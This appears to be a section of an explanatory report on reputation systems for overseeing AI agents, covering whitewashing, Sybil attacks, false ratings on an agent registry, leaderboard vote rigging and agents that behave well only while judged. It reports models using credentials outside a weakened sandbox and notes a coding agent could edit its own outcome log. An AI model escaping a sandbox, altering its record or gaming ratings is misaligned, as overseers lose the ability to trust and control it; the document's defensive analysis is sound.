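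Friedman and Resnick prefer names that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one pseudonym per person in each community, using encryption that hides which pseudonym it has certified. Players can then distrust anyone without a certificate and welcome newcomers who have one.

This result applies most directly to open marketplaces, where an unknown developer can register agents cheaply. A large AI company cannot easily abandon its name, so customers can hold it responsible for one model when they choose the next. However, the result assumes that all players have the same ability and choose only whether to behave well. A permanent name gives an honest company a reason to try hard, but its new model may still be worse at the team's work.

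### What an established record was worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much less buyers would pay a seller with no record. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He prepared 200 matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. He gave all buyers the same service.

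In the 198 pairs analysed, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under new names. After accounting for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% range runs from about −1% to 19%, so the size of the premium is uncertain. Some of it may also reflect buyers' own past dealings with Swanson, since his former customers bid more often on lots under his usual name.

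The premium is small compared with what a dishonest seller might gain. Someone who made $100 from a fraud and then changed names would need about 80 sales at the lower price to lose as much. But recovering the premium would take a while. Sellers using new names received between 5 and 17 positive ratings during the experiment, and these did not measurably narrow the price gap.

Resnick and colleagues then gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings. In 35 further pairs, the names with negatives sold 40% of their lots and the names without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet early complaints help predict later ones. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller already had one, compared with 0.7% if the seller had none. Resnick and colleagues suspect that buyers looked only at the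 net score, which hardly differed between the two groups. A single score for a new AI model may hide the same warning from reviewers, so early failures are worth showing separately.

### Rules, references and stereotypes

An overseer usually knows something about a new AI model, such as who made it or who has used it. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) presents a trust model that uses this kind of information alongside direct experience and witness reports. Its scores run from −1 to +1.

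One component of the model applies rules about roles. Each rule gives an expected performance and a weight for how strongly the owner believes the rule. In the paper's examples, a buyer expects an ordinary seller to deliver slightly less than promised (−0.2, with a weight of 0.3) and a government seller to deliver what it promised (0, with a weight of 0.9). If several rules apply, the model takes the weighted average of their expected performances.

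The reviewing team could write similar rules on a scale from 0 to 1. It might expect 0.9 from a vendor whose earlier models did well, with a weight of 0.6, and 0.6 from an unfamiliar reseller, with a weight of 0.3. A model from that vendor bought through that reseller would start at (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.80. That score is only as reliable as the judgment of the person who writes the rules. Huynh and colleagues left role-based rules out of their experiments because the right rules depend so much on the application.

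FIRE also lets an agent show a new client references from earlier ones. After each job, the agent asks its client for a signed rating. It cannot alter these ratings, but it can choose which ones to show. An agent that did 30 of 40 jobs well could present its ten best ratings, and a client who treated them as a full record would give it a score of 0.92. A client can limit this by asking for ratings from the last 20 jobs in sequence, or by choosing at random which former clients to contact.

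References matter less as experience grows, because FIRE weights each source by its importance and its reliability. Reliability rises with the number of ratings and falls if they disagree. Huynh and colleagues gave direct experience an importance of 2.0 and references 0.5. Suppose an agent's references average 0.8 with a reliability of 0.6. With nothing else to go on, its score is 0.8. If the client's own dealings then average 0.2 with a reliability of 0.5, the score falls to:

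(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 2.0 × 0.5) = 0.34

In a simulated marketplace, consumers who used references gained about 1.5 points more from their first interaction, on a scale from −10 to 10, than consumers who relied only on experience and witnesses. They stayed ahead for 44 interactions. After that they occasionally did slightly worse, because providers always showed their best ratings. Huynh and colleagues assumed that everyone reported honestly, so the experiment does not show how well references work when some are forged.

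Instead of writing rules by hand, an overseer can learn them from parties with similar features. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, in *Reputation assessment*, describe a method by Burnett, Norman and Sycara that learns which visible traits go with good performance and predicts a newcomer's score from its traits. This prediction, called a stereotype, shifts the beta distribution strongly when direct experience is scarce and very little when it is plentiful. If *a* is the predicted score, a simple version is:

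score = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

Setting *a* to 0.5 gives the uniform prior. If agents built on the same model with the same tools have succeeded 90% of the time, a newcomer of that kind starts at 0.90. After six good outcomes and four bad ones, it scores 0.65. After 60 good and 40 bad, it scores 0.61, and the stereotype has almost no effect on the score.

An overseer that has no experience with a newcomer's exact type can judge it by a broader category. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that judges a provider in Japan from experience with providers in China by treating both as Asian, which also shows how crude such generalisations can be. In the simulations in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes*, Sreenivas and Cohen found that agents did best when they relied mainly on their own memory and used stereotypes as a last resort.

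Stereotypes work badly when the traits they are based on are easy to copy. If agents that advertise a security certificate get a high starting score, careless developers will advertise one too. An unfavourable stereotype can also last too long, because an overseer who never tries agents of that kind collects no outcomes that could correct it.

### A supervised trial

An overseer can also give a new model work and check all of it. *AgentReputation* suggests starting new agents on tasks in a sandbox (a closed environment where mistakes do no damage outside it), asking them to complete demonstration tasks, or requiring a larger deposit. It leaves the right balance between these options to future experiments.

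At the checking rule's 2.5% threshold for changes that cost $1,000 to fix, the trial lasts 39 clean changes, which cost $780 to read. Even if reviewers notice every fault during the trial, an agent that fails 5% of the time, twice the acceptable rate, has a 14% chance of getting through 39 changes without a failure. An agent that fails only 1% of the time has a 32% chance of at least one failure, after which it needs at least 79 changes to qualify.

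A trial protects the team but may not deter a whitewasher. The team does the reading, so a vendor who returns under a new name loses little except time. Following Friedman and Resnick's argument, the team could shift some of the expense to the newcomer, for example by paying a lower price during the trial. They also point out that starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is less efficient than having them pay veterans, because low stakes reduce the value of the work for both sides.

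### Inheriting part of a predecessor's record

For a new version of a familiar model, the most obvious evidence is the old version's record. Suppose the predecessor succeeded in 950 of 1,000 tasks. Counting the whole record would treat the two versions as the same system, and ignoring it would treat the successor as a complete stranger. If the team gives the old record a weight of 2%, it becomes 19 successes and 1 failure. Used in place of the uniform prior, these counts start the successor at 19/20 = 0.95. The table shows how its score then depends on its own first 30 tasks:

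| Successor's first 30 tasks | Uniform prior | Old record at 2% | Old record at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30 good, 0 bad | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 27 good, 3 bad | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 21 good, 9 bad | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

A successor that fails nine of its first 30 tasks loses less than one point if its predecessor's record counts at full weight, but 15 points if that record counts at 2%.

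The weight expresses a belief about how much versions differ. If the old success rate is *p* and a new version's rate typically differs from it by *d* (as a standard deviation), the properties of the beta distribution give the number of outcomes to inherit:

inherited outcomes = p × (1 − p) / d² − 1

When *p* is 0.95, a typical change of five percentage points justifies inheriting 18 outcomes, close to the 20 in the example. A typical change of two points justifies inheriting 118, and one of ten points only about four. A team that has worked with several versions can estimate *d* from those versions' records instead of guessing the weight.

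The team can count pre-release tests in the same way. At a weight of 2%, passing 450 of 500 test tasks counts as 9 successes and 1 failure. A small weight does not correct any bias in the test results, however. If earlier models passed 90% of the tests but succeeded at 75% of real tasks, the team should start the new model nearer 0.75 than 0.90. It also has to consider whether tests predict behaviour in deployment at all.

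Inherited evidence can end checking too early. If the predecessor succeeded in 990 of 1,000 tasks, its record, weighted at 2%, gives the successor an estimated failure rate of 1%. This meets the 2.5% threshold before anyone has seen the successor's work. A vendor could exploit this by building a record with an expensive model and then releasing a cheaper one under the same name. The team can use the old record to decide how long the trial should be, but should still require some successes from the new model before leaving any of its work unchecked.

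### When the successor is a different kind of system

Successive versions can differ by far more than five points. Anthropic tested whether Claude models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened would use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

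If the overseer scored the old version on 1,000 such scenarios and carries that record over at 2% weight, the new version starts at 0.60. After 29 good outcomes and 1 bad one, it scores 0.82. A uniform prior would give 0.94, which is much closer to the true value of 0.97. With the inherited record, the score stays below 0.95 for about 350 scenarios.

That error only leads to unnecessary checks. If the versions arrived in the opposite order, the worse model would start at 0.97 and still score about 0.75 after 30 scenarios, although its true rate is 0.60.

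The overseer can protect itself by checking how unlikely the new model's first outcomes would be if the inherited record applied. If a new coding model inherits 19 successes and 1 failure, the chance of nine or more failures in its first 30 tasks is about 0.7%. Suppose the model fails nine. A team that discards inherited records when this chance is below 1% would return to the uniform prior and give the model a score of 0.69. The same rule would discard the old record in both versions of the sandbox example. The team can apply the rule only after checking those 30 tasks, so it cannot replace the trial.

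### Borrowing evidence from related skills

A model can also be new to one kind of task after a long record on others. Yihan Xia and Taotao Wang study this case in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, published in June 2026. Their formula lets an agent's score for one skill borrow from its record on related skills:

score for a skill = (n × o + β × sum of n′ × o′) / (n + β × sum of n′)

Here *n* is the number of outcomes in the skill being scored and *o* is their average. For each related skill, n′ and o′ are the same figures, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to its outcomes. Suppose an agent has succeeded in one of two tasks on Splitwise, an app for sharing expenses, and in 21 of 24 on Venmo, a payment app. With β at 0, it scores 0.50 for Splitwise. With β at 0.1, it scores (1 + 2.1) / (2 + 2.4) = 0.70. With β at 1, which pools the two records completely, it scores 0.85.

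Xia and Wang first tested the formula on 12 simulated agents with four skills, divided into two groups of related skills. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen agent's true ability falls short of the best available agent's. When agents differed strongly and had one outcome per skill, borrowing across skills cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage faded as outcomes accumulated, because each skill's own record became good enough to judge by. When agents were much alike, a single overall score did as well as borrowing. When the skills were unrelated, fixed borrowing made choices slightly worse. Borrowing in proportion to the measured correlation between skills avoided this.

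They then analysed published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. The agents combined four designs with four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each agent attempted the same 168 tasks across seven apps. Different agents came first in different apps. Using the best overall agent for every task gave a success rate of 48.8%. Using the best agent for each app gave 54.2%, and choosing the best agent for each task in hindsight gave 79.8%.

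Xia and Wang treat separate scores as worthwhile when choosing by skill gains at least 0.03, choosing by task gains at least 0.05, and no single agent wins every skill. They applied this test to five sets of AppWorld tasks, with performance graded from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Outcomes per agent and app | Correlation between apps | Gain from choosing by app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
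| Standard set, difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Standard set, difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Standard set, difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder challenge set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

They attribute the pattern to correlation, since specialists are more useful when skill in one app is less predictive of skill in another. Luck could also explain it. The same outcomes were used to pick the best agent for each app and to measure how good it was, so the gain could not be negative, and luck has more effect when there are few outcomes. The gain was smallest where there were the most outcomes. A fairer test would pick the agents on half of the tasks and score them on the other half.

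### How an easy skill can buy trust in another

The formula that helps a newcomer can also help an impostor. Xia and Wang modelled an attacker with a perfect record on an AppWorld note-taking app and no ability at phone tasks. Scores on the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing between them looked legitimate. The attacker has no phone outcomes, so *n* is zero. If *B* is its number of note-taking successes, its phone score is:

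(β × B × 1) / (β × B) = 1

β and *B* cancel, so one success at taking notes earns a perfect score for phone tasks. The router, the program that assigns tasks to agents, then gave the attacker all the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. A whitewasher with a new name and eight note-taking successes did equally well.

The attack can also distort the test of whether separate scores help. For this pair of skills, the true gain was 0.19. If the attacker's perfect note-taking record counted towards the best overall agent, the gain appeared to be −0.06, and an overseer would have concluded that separate scores did harm.

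Limiting the number of note-taking tasks or lowering β does not help, because both cancel out. Borrowing only between correlated skills fails because these skills really are correlated among honest agents. Xia and Wang could detect every attacker by looking for a perfect record in one skill and no record in the other, but detection helps only if the router acts on it.

The successful defence refused any borrowing until an agent had at least one outcome in the skill itself, which brought regret back to 0. An attacker can get around this by attempting one phone task and failing, but then needs 64 note-taking successes to win the phone tasks. After two failures, 64 were not enough. Xia and Wang therefore say that the defence limits the attack but does not eliminate it. It is weaker still against an attacker with a little ability, since one lucky success at a phone task would restore the perfect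 score.

Much of the trouble arises because the formula has no prior. If the overseer adds a uniform prior, which counts as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a single note-taking success at β = 0.1 gives a phone score of 1.1/2.1 = 0.52. Passing 0.90 would take more than 80 successes, and a limit on borrowed evidence would become effective. An attacker with plenty of easy tasks could still collect that many, so the overseer needs the other defence as well.

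If a direct outcome is required, the overseer also can't use borrowed evidence when a new agent has no other evidence. The overseer has to give the agent a few supervised phone tasks before any other record counts. Xia and Wang's results cover only tasks where a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

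## False ratings and fake identities

Anyone who can post reports to a shared record can invent the outcomes, whereas the attacker who used note-taking to win phone tasks had to take the notes. Ballot stuffing means posting false good reports to raise a score, and bad-mouthing means posting false bad ones to lower a competitor's. Parties may also collude, as when two vendors agree to have their agents praise each other. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many identities and so needs no partners. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, classify attacks by the part of the system they exploit. The attacks described here all exploit the pooled reports, so an overseer can't prevent them by judging its own outcomes more carefully.

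### How few false reports it takes

Suppose a team relies on any agent whose pooled beta score reaches 0.90. With a uniform prior, an agent with *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones needs this many false good reports to qualify:

(0.90 × (r + s + 2) − (r + 1)) / 0.10

To push a better agent below 0.90, a competitor needs slightly more than this many false bad reports:

(r + 1) / 0.90 − (r + s + 2)

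| Real record | Honest score | Attack | False reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Ballot stuffing | 8 |
| 70 good, 30 bad | 0.70 | Ballot stuffing | 208 |
| 700 good, 300 bad | 0.70 | Ballot stuffing | 2,008 |
| 95 good, 5 bad | 0.94 | Bad-mouthing | 5 |
| 950 good, 50 bad | 0.95 | Bad-mouthing | 55 |

At this threshold, an attacker needs nine false successes to hide one real failure, but only one false failure to cancel nine real successes. In these examples, raising a mediocre agent above the threshold takes about 40 times as many false reports as pushing a good one below it. The imbalance grows with the threshold. At 0.99, hiding one failure takes 99 false successes. The longer an agent's real record, the more false reports an attacker needs, but this helps only if the attacker has to spend money, time or other resources on each report.

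The rater filters described earlier limit how much weight each rater gets. They protect less against an attacker who can replace one influential rater with a thousand minor ones.

### Why a formula that treats everyone alike cannot stop Sybils

An authority could prevent Sybil attacks by giving each person or company only one identity. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites Douceur's result that nothing else can prevent them completely, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no scoring formula can make the extra identities useless if it treats all parties alike.

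Their theorem concerns reputation functions, which take a network of arrows showing how far each party trusts each of the others and give every party a score. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the parties does not change the scores. A party's score then depends only on its position in the network. Adding up everyone's counts is symmetric, and so is the original PageRank method for ranking web pages.

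The attacker can create any number of identities, draw any arrows among them, and divide the trust it already receives between them, but it cannot create trust from honest parties. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), distinguishes two kinds of protection. A function is value-Sybilproof if none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker did alone. It is rank-Sybilproof if none of those identities can catch up with a party that used to rank above the attacker. A theorem shows that no symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof, leaving aside useless ones that give everybody the same score.

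The proof works by copying the network. Suppose companies A, B and C rate one another, and C comes last. C creates three identities, A′, B′ and C′, and has them rate one another exactly as the real companies do. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function gives A′ the same score as A. C therefore owns an identity that ties with A, which used to outrank C. If C makes ten copies of the network, it owns ten of the eleven identities tied for first place, and an overseer who picks one of them at random will choose one of C's 91% of the time.

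Loiseau also gives a stronger theorem, in which the attacker doesn't need to copy a whole network. No symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof, even against an attacker limited to one extra identity. The theorems show that a symmetric formula can't provide the protection by itself and needs something else, such as a charge for each identity. They do not show that every attack is cheap or that every network is easy to fool.

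The theorem does not apply to an asymmetric function, because such a function starts from a party that the overseer already trusts. One example, maximum flow, treats each arrow as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and scores a party by the largest flow that can reach it from the overseer. In the copied network, no pipe leads from the overseer to A′, so A′ scores zero. If honest parties have given C a total of 5 units of trust, none of C's identities can score more than 5, however much they praise one another.

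Maximum flow is value-Sybilproof but not rank-Sybilproof, because an attacker can still rise in rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose the overseer trusts V with 5 units and W with 3, and V trusts W with 3. W scores 6 and V scores 5. If V moves its trust from W to a spare identity that nobody else trusts, W drops to 3 and V comes first. PathRank avoids this problem by using only the best chain of trust from the overseer. If W ranks above V, W's best chain cannot pass through V, so V cannot lower W's score by withdrawing its trust.

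Even these guarantees cover only one identity at a time. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can profit from the sum of its identities' scores. If C has 5 units of trust and puts a hundred Sybils behind it, each can score 5, and together they may win a hundred times as much work. *MeritRank* (2022) also finds that maximum flow and random-walk scores remain vulnerable to Sybils.

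Some methods from earlier sections are already asymmetric. EigenTrust has pre-trusted peers, and Jøsang and Ismail's discount gives no weight to any rater whose reports the overseer has never checked. The drawback is that two overseers can reach different scores from the same reports.

### False feedback in a public registry of AI agents

The most detailed evidence about AI agents comes from ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents and posting feedback about them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the standard's launch on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May 2026. The data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

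The registry forbids an agent's owner or operator from rating it, but anyone else can rate it, even without having used it. An owner can get around the rule by opening another wallet (an account on the blockchain). The new wallet needs currency to pay transaction fees, and the transfer that funds it leaves a trace. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet, who first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including sources shared across blockchains.

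| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder does not prove a shared owner, because an exchange or a platform can be the first to fund many unrelated users. Xiong and colleagues removed some of these cases by excluding funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain). They also found that the largest groups moved through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. The exact percentages are uncertain, but this pattern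 seems unlikely to be mostly honest feedback.

The costs are so low because a false report costs only the transaction fee and most agents have few ratings. The registry's own summary is a plain average of whatever numbers reviewers enter, with almost no limit on their size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even if the registry accepted only values from 0 to 100, an attacker could raise an average of *m* over *n* ratings to 90 by adding this many perfect ratings, rounded up:

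n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90)

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four. The median agent on each chain needed one.

A beta score would prevent manipulation by a single extreme value, but manipulation would still be cheap. At Base's fee, the 208 false reports that raise the score of an agent with 70 good and 30 bad outcomes to 0.90 would cost 56 cents. The five that bring down its better competitor would cost just over one cent. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

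The study does not show that anyone lost money through false ratings. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service, so many of the ratings may concern agents that nobody uses. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9.1 points on BSC.

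ERC-8004's specification warns that an unfiltered average is open to Sybils, and expects users or outside services to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to rate the reviewers do not exist yet. They reported their findings to the standard's proposers and recommend six changes:

- Hide registered identities that have no working agent behind them.
- Give each kind of rating a fixed scale, since some reviewers now use 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label.
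- Replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean, and limit how much each reviewer counts.
- Require proof of a payment or task, which at least 98.7% of the feedback on every chain lacked.
- Make feedback cost more as its influence grows, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer forfeits.
- Group reviewers by funder and limit the influence of each group.

Xiong and colleagues have not tested these changes, and some would be weak alone. A median withstands false ratings only while they are a minority, and flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the feedback on BSC and Base. An attacker can supply proof of payment by paying its own agent from another of its wallets, losing only the fee. It could also fund its wallets from different sources. The fifth recommendation addresses the underlying problem most directly, because having a bigger effect on the score would cost more.

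### Ratings that an attacker has to pay for

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rating designed so that influencing it costs money. The rating is based on payments rather than reviews. These payments are made, mostly in the digital dollar USDC, through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services one request at a time. The researchers work at Circle, which issues USDC and therefore has a commercial interest in this market.

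Anduin rates a new provider by following payments outward from the buyer. It starts with providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. One other customer has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new provider, N. Another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three versions, which rate N differently:

- The flow version computes the maximum flow from the buyer to N, which is 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's $4.
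- The sum version gives each customer a separate copy of the buyer's $4, so the first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5.
- The amplified version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the two customers who link P to N, and lets them share the result. The rating is 8.

Fake identities (Sybils) gain little from paying one another. Every route from the buyer to a fake provider includes a payment from a fake customer to a provider that the buyer already uses. If that provider is honest, the attacker never gets the money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars on such payments cannot raise a fake provider's rating above *m* in any version, however many identities it creates.

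Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. They calculated each rating from 90 days of payments, then checked whether it ranked first the new provider that a buyer later chose. Only 813 buyers made a choice suitable for this test in the following 30 days. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to get a fake provider ranked first for all 813.

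| Rating | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, flow version | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, sum version | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The amplified version predicted choices about as well as counting shared customers did, and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting all customers looks secure only because an attacker needs millions of fake payments to overtake the most popular provider. Reaching the top ten costs $848 when all customers are counted and $1,145 under the amplified version. An overseer that chooses among the top ten is therefore much less protected than one that always picks the top-ranked provider.

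The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so a fraud that captured more than that share could still be profitable. Targeting only the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending. The proof also limits each fake provider separately, so once an attacker has paid for its fake customers, those customers can support a hundred fake providers for little more than transaction fees. Stannat and colleagues identified the same weakness in maximum flow.

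Anduin also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. A dishonest firm could get around this by selling the buyer something cheap and sound, then having its fake customers pay it. The test measured whether buyers chose a provider, not whether the provider did good work. If many customers mistakenly choose the same bad provider, Anduin will recommend it. A buyer who has made no payments gets no ratings, and a new provider has none until a customer in the buyer's network tries it.

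### Limiting the money at risk

An overseer can also accept that some ratings will be wrong and limit the losses they can cause. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a paper from Purdue University, Google and the blockchain company Mysten Labs, describes a payment system in which each link of trust from one party to another has a dollar limit. A payment goes through only if the routes from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity. The system then reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the work. Good or neutral feedback releases it for later payments, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

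Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a dishonest group through two arrows, each worth $10. The group can create thousands of identities and declare trust of $1,000 between each pair, but AgentValve limits honest buyers' total exposure to the group to $20 at any time. Each payment reserves capacity, so a hundred Sybils have to share that $20. Under an ordinary maximum-flow score, each of them could use the same trust.

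AgentValve faces a new form of bad-mouthing, in which a malicious buyer can pay honest sellers and then complain falsely to destroy capacity that others need. To limit the damage, AgentValve restricts the number of arrows in a route. If the limit is *H*, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity between them. With a limit of four arrows, $100 of payments could destroy up to $300 of capacity.

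Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from 2026 Ethereum transactions. Losses stayed within the limit under attacks with up to 10,000 Sybils, and some attacks on capacity did as much damage as the formula allows. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The median payment in the Anduin data was one cent, so at that price AgentValve would suit larger purchases.

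The scheme must start with a set of honest parties, which the designers call trust roots, and its buyers must notice bad work. If an AI buyer accepts a plausible but wrong answer, it will report success and release the capacity, making it available for another fraud.

Prost ranks each party by the weakest of several signals, so inflating one signal gains nothing if another stays low. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities lost rank once the manipulation went beyond a low level. But honest parties' rankings also matched their quality less closely.

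### Model leaderboards as reputation systems

Many people first encounter an AI model's reputation on a public leaderboard. The best known, Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two answers to the same prompt from unnamed models, asks which is better, and combines the votes into a score for each model. The voters are anonymous and their votes count equally, so the theorem about symmetric functions gives reason to worry.

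Two studies from January 2025 tested how many false votes would change the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could promote or demote a model in an offline simulation of the site that had no bot protection or similar defences. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because an attacker can learn to recognise a model from its answers.

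Voting only when the favoured model appears is an inefficient way to rig Chatbot Arena. With more than 190 models on the site, that model took part in only about 1% of contests, so casting 500 votes for it would take about 50,000 contests. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a more efficient attack that also uses the other contests, since a vote between any two models can affect the ranking of a third. For example, voting against a close competitor can help the favoured model. In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

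Neither result shows that anyone rigged the real leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's developers worked with the researchers behind the first study on defences that made such attacks substantially more expensive, and began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. These defences make each false identity more expensive to create, but leave the scoring formula as open to manipulation as before.

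A provider can also distort the ranking without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of contests.

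Part of such a gain is luck. If a provider submits ten identical models and each score contains random error, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* confirmed on the live site that submitting several versions can give an advantage even when the models are identical or nearly so. An agent gains the same kind of advantage by showing a new client only its ten best references, and the remedy is similar. An overseer needs either to know how many versions the provider tested or to rescore the published model on new votes.

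The study also found that the site showed voters closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models, which gave their developers more data about what voters like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well a model does on long tasks with real consequences. Even if every vote were honest, the reviewing team could learn little from such a rank about changes to its payments code.

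### Who needs to worry

The danger depends mostly on who can submit ratings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments inside one organisation, deployments shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority.

The reviewing team has little use for Sybil defences, which guard against fake identities, because it works inside one organisation and chose the colleagues and tools that act as raters. A vendor or competitor cannot open an account to add false successes. A reviewer under pressure to merge quickly may still approve bad work, and a coding agent that can edit the outcome log could change its own record. The team can remove the agent's permission to edit the log and have a second person recheck a sample of verdicts.

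When several companies pool their records under a contract, each member can have one known identity, which rules out most Sybil attacks, but members can still file false reports. A member that sells a competing agent needs to invent only five failures to push the score of an agent with 95 successes and 5 failures below 0.90. Because identities are fixed, the other members can track whether each member's reports prove accurate and ask for the logs behind a damaging complaint.

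In an open market, an overseer faces all of these attacks, including whitewashing. A hundred perfect ratings from unknown wallets on Base might be fake, since posting them costs only 27 cents. The overseer should ignore ratings that do not trace back to a party whose reports it has checked, give an unfamiliar agent a supervised trial, and limit how much it can lose to agents that may share an owner.

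## Models that behave well while they are being judged

In May 2000, an eBay bidder offered $135,805 for an abstract painting that looked like a lost work by the Californian artist Richard Diebenkorn but was a fake. The seller and his associates had built up good ratings by praising one another and by completing honest sales. eBay cancelled the sale after finding that the seller had bid in his own auction. A filter for fake praise would have removed some of the ratings, but the ones from honest sales were true. Those ratings were evidence of how the seller treated buyers of cheap goods, but very weak evidence of what he would do when one sale could bring in $135,805.

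*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, 2010) uses the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers to study how sellers' conduct changes over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster but hurt sales much less. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have stopped trying because they had decided to leave, and others may have left because complaints had driven their buyers away. In both cases, a score averaged over the seller's whole career overstated how well the seller treated the last customers.

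### The income that a betrayal puts at risk

Economists usually explain good conduct by the income that bad conduct would forfeit. Suppose a party earns 10 in every round while its customers trust it, and values income in each round at 0.95 times income in the round before. If one betrayal ends all later business, the future income at stake is:

10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 190

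The party therefore gains from a betrayal only if it brings in at least 190 more than honest dealing would. At the same discount factor, a seller would need to earn about $7,150 a round for future income to outweigh a gain of $135,805.

The deterrent is weaker if customers may not notice the betrayal. If they notice half the time, the expected loss is only 95. The deterrent also weakens as the last round approaches. Future income is worth 76 with ten rounds to come and 27 with three, and in the last round there is none.

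Trust can also increase the temptation, because an overseer who gives an agent wider permissions as its score rises raises what the agent could gain from one bad act. Even a large random sample of the agent's routine changes does not show what it would do when first given access to customers' card numbers. A cap on what any single action can take or destroy keeps the temptation below the income at stake, and the overseer can set one without knowing the agent's motives.

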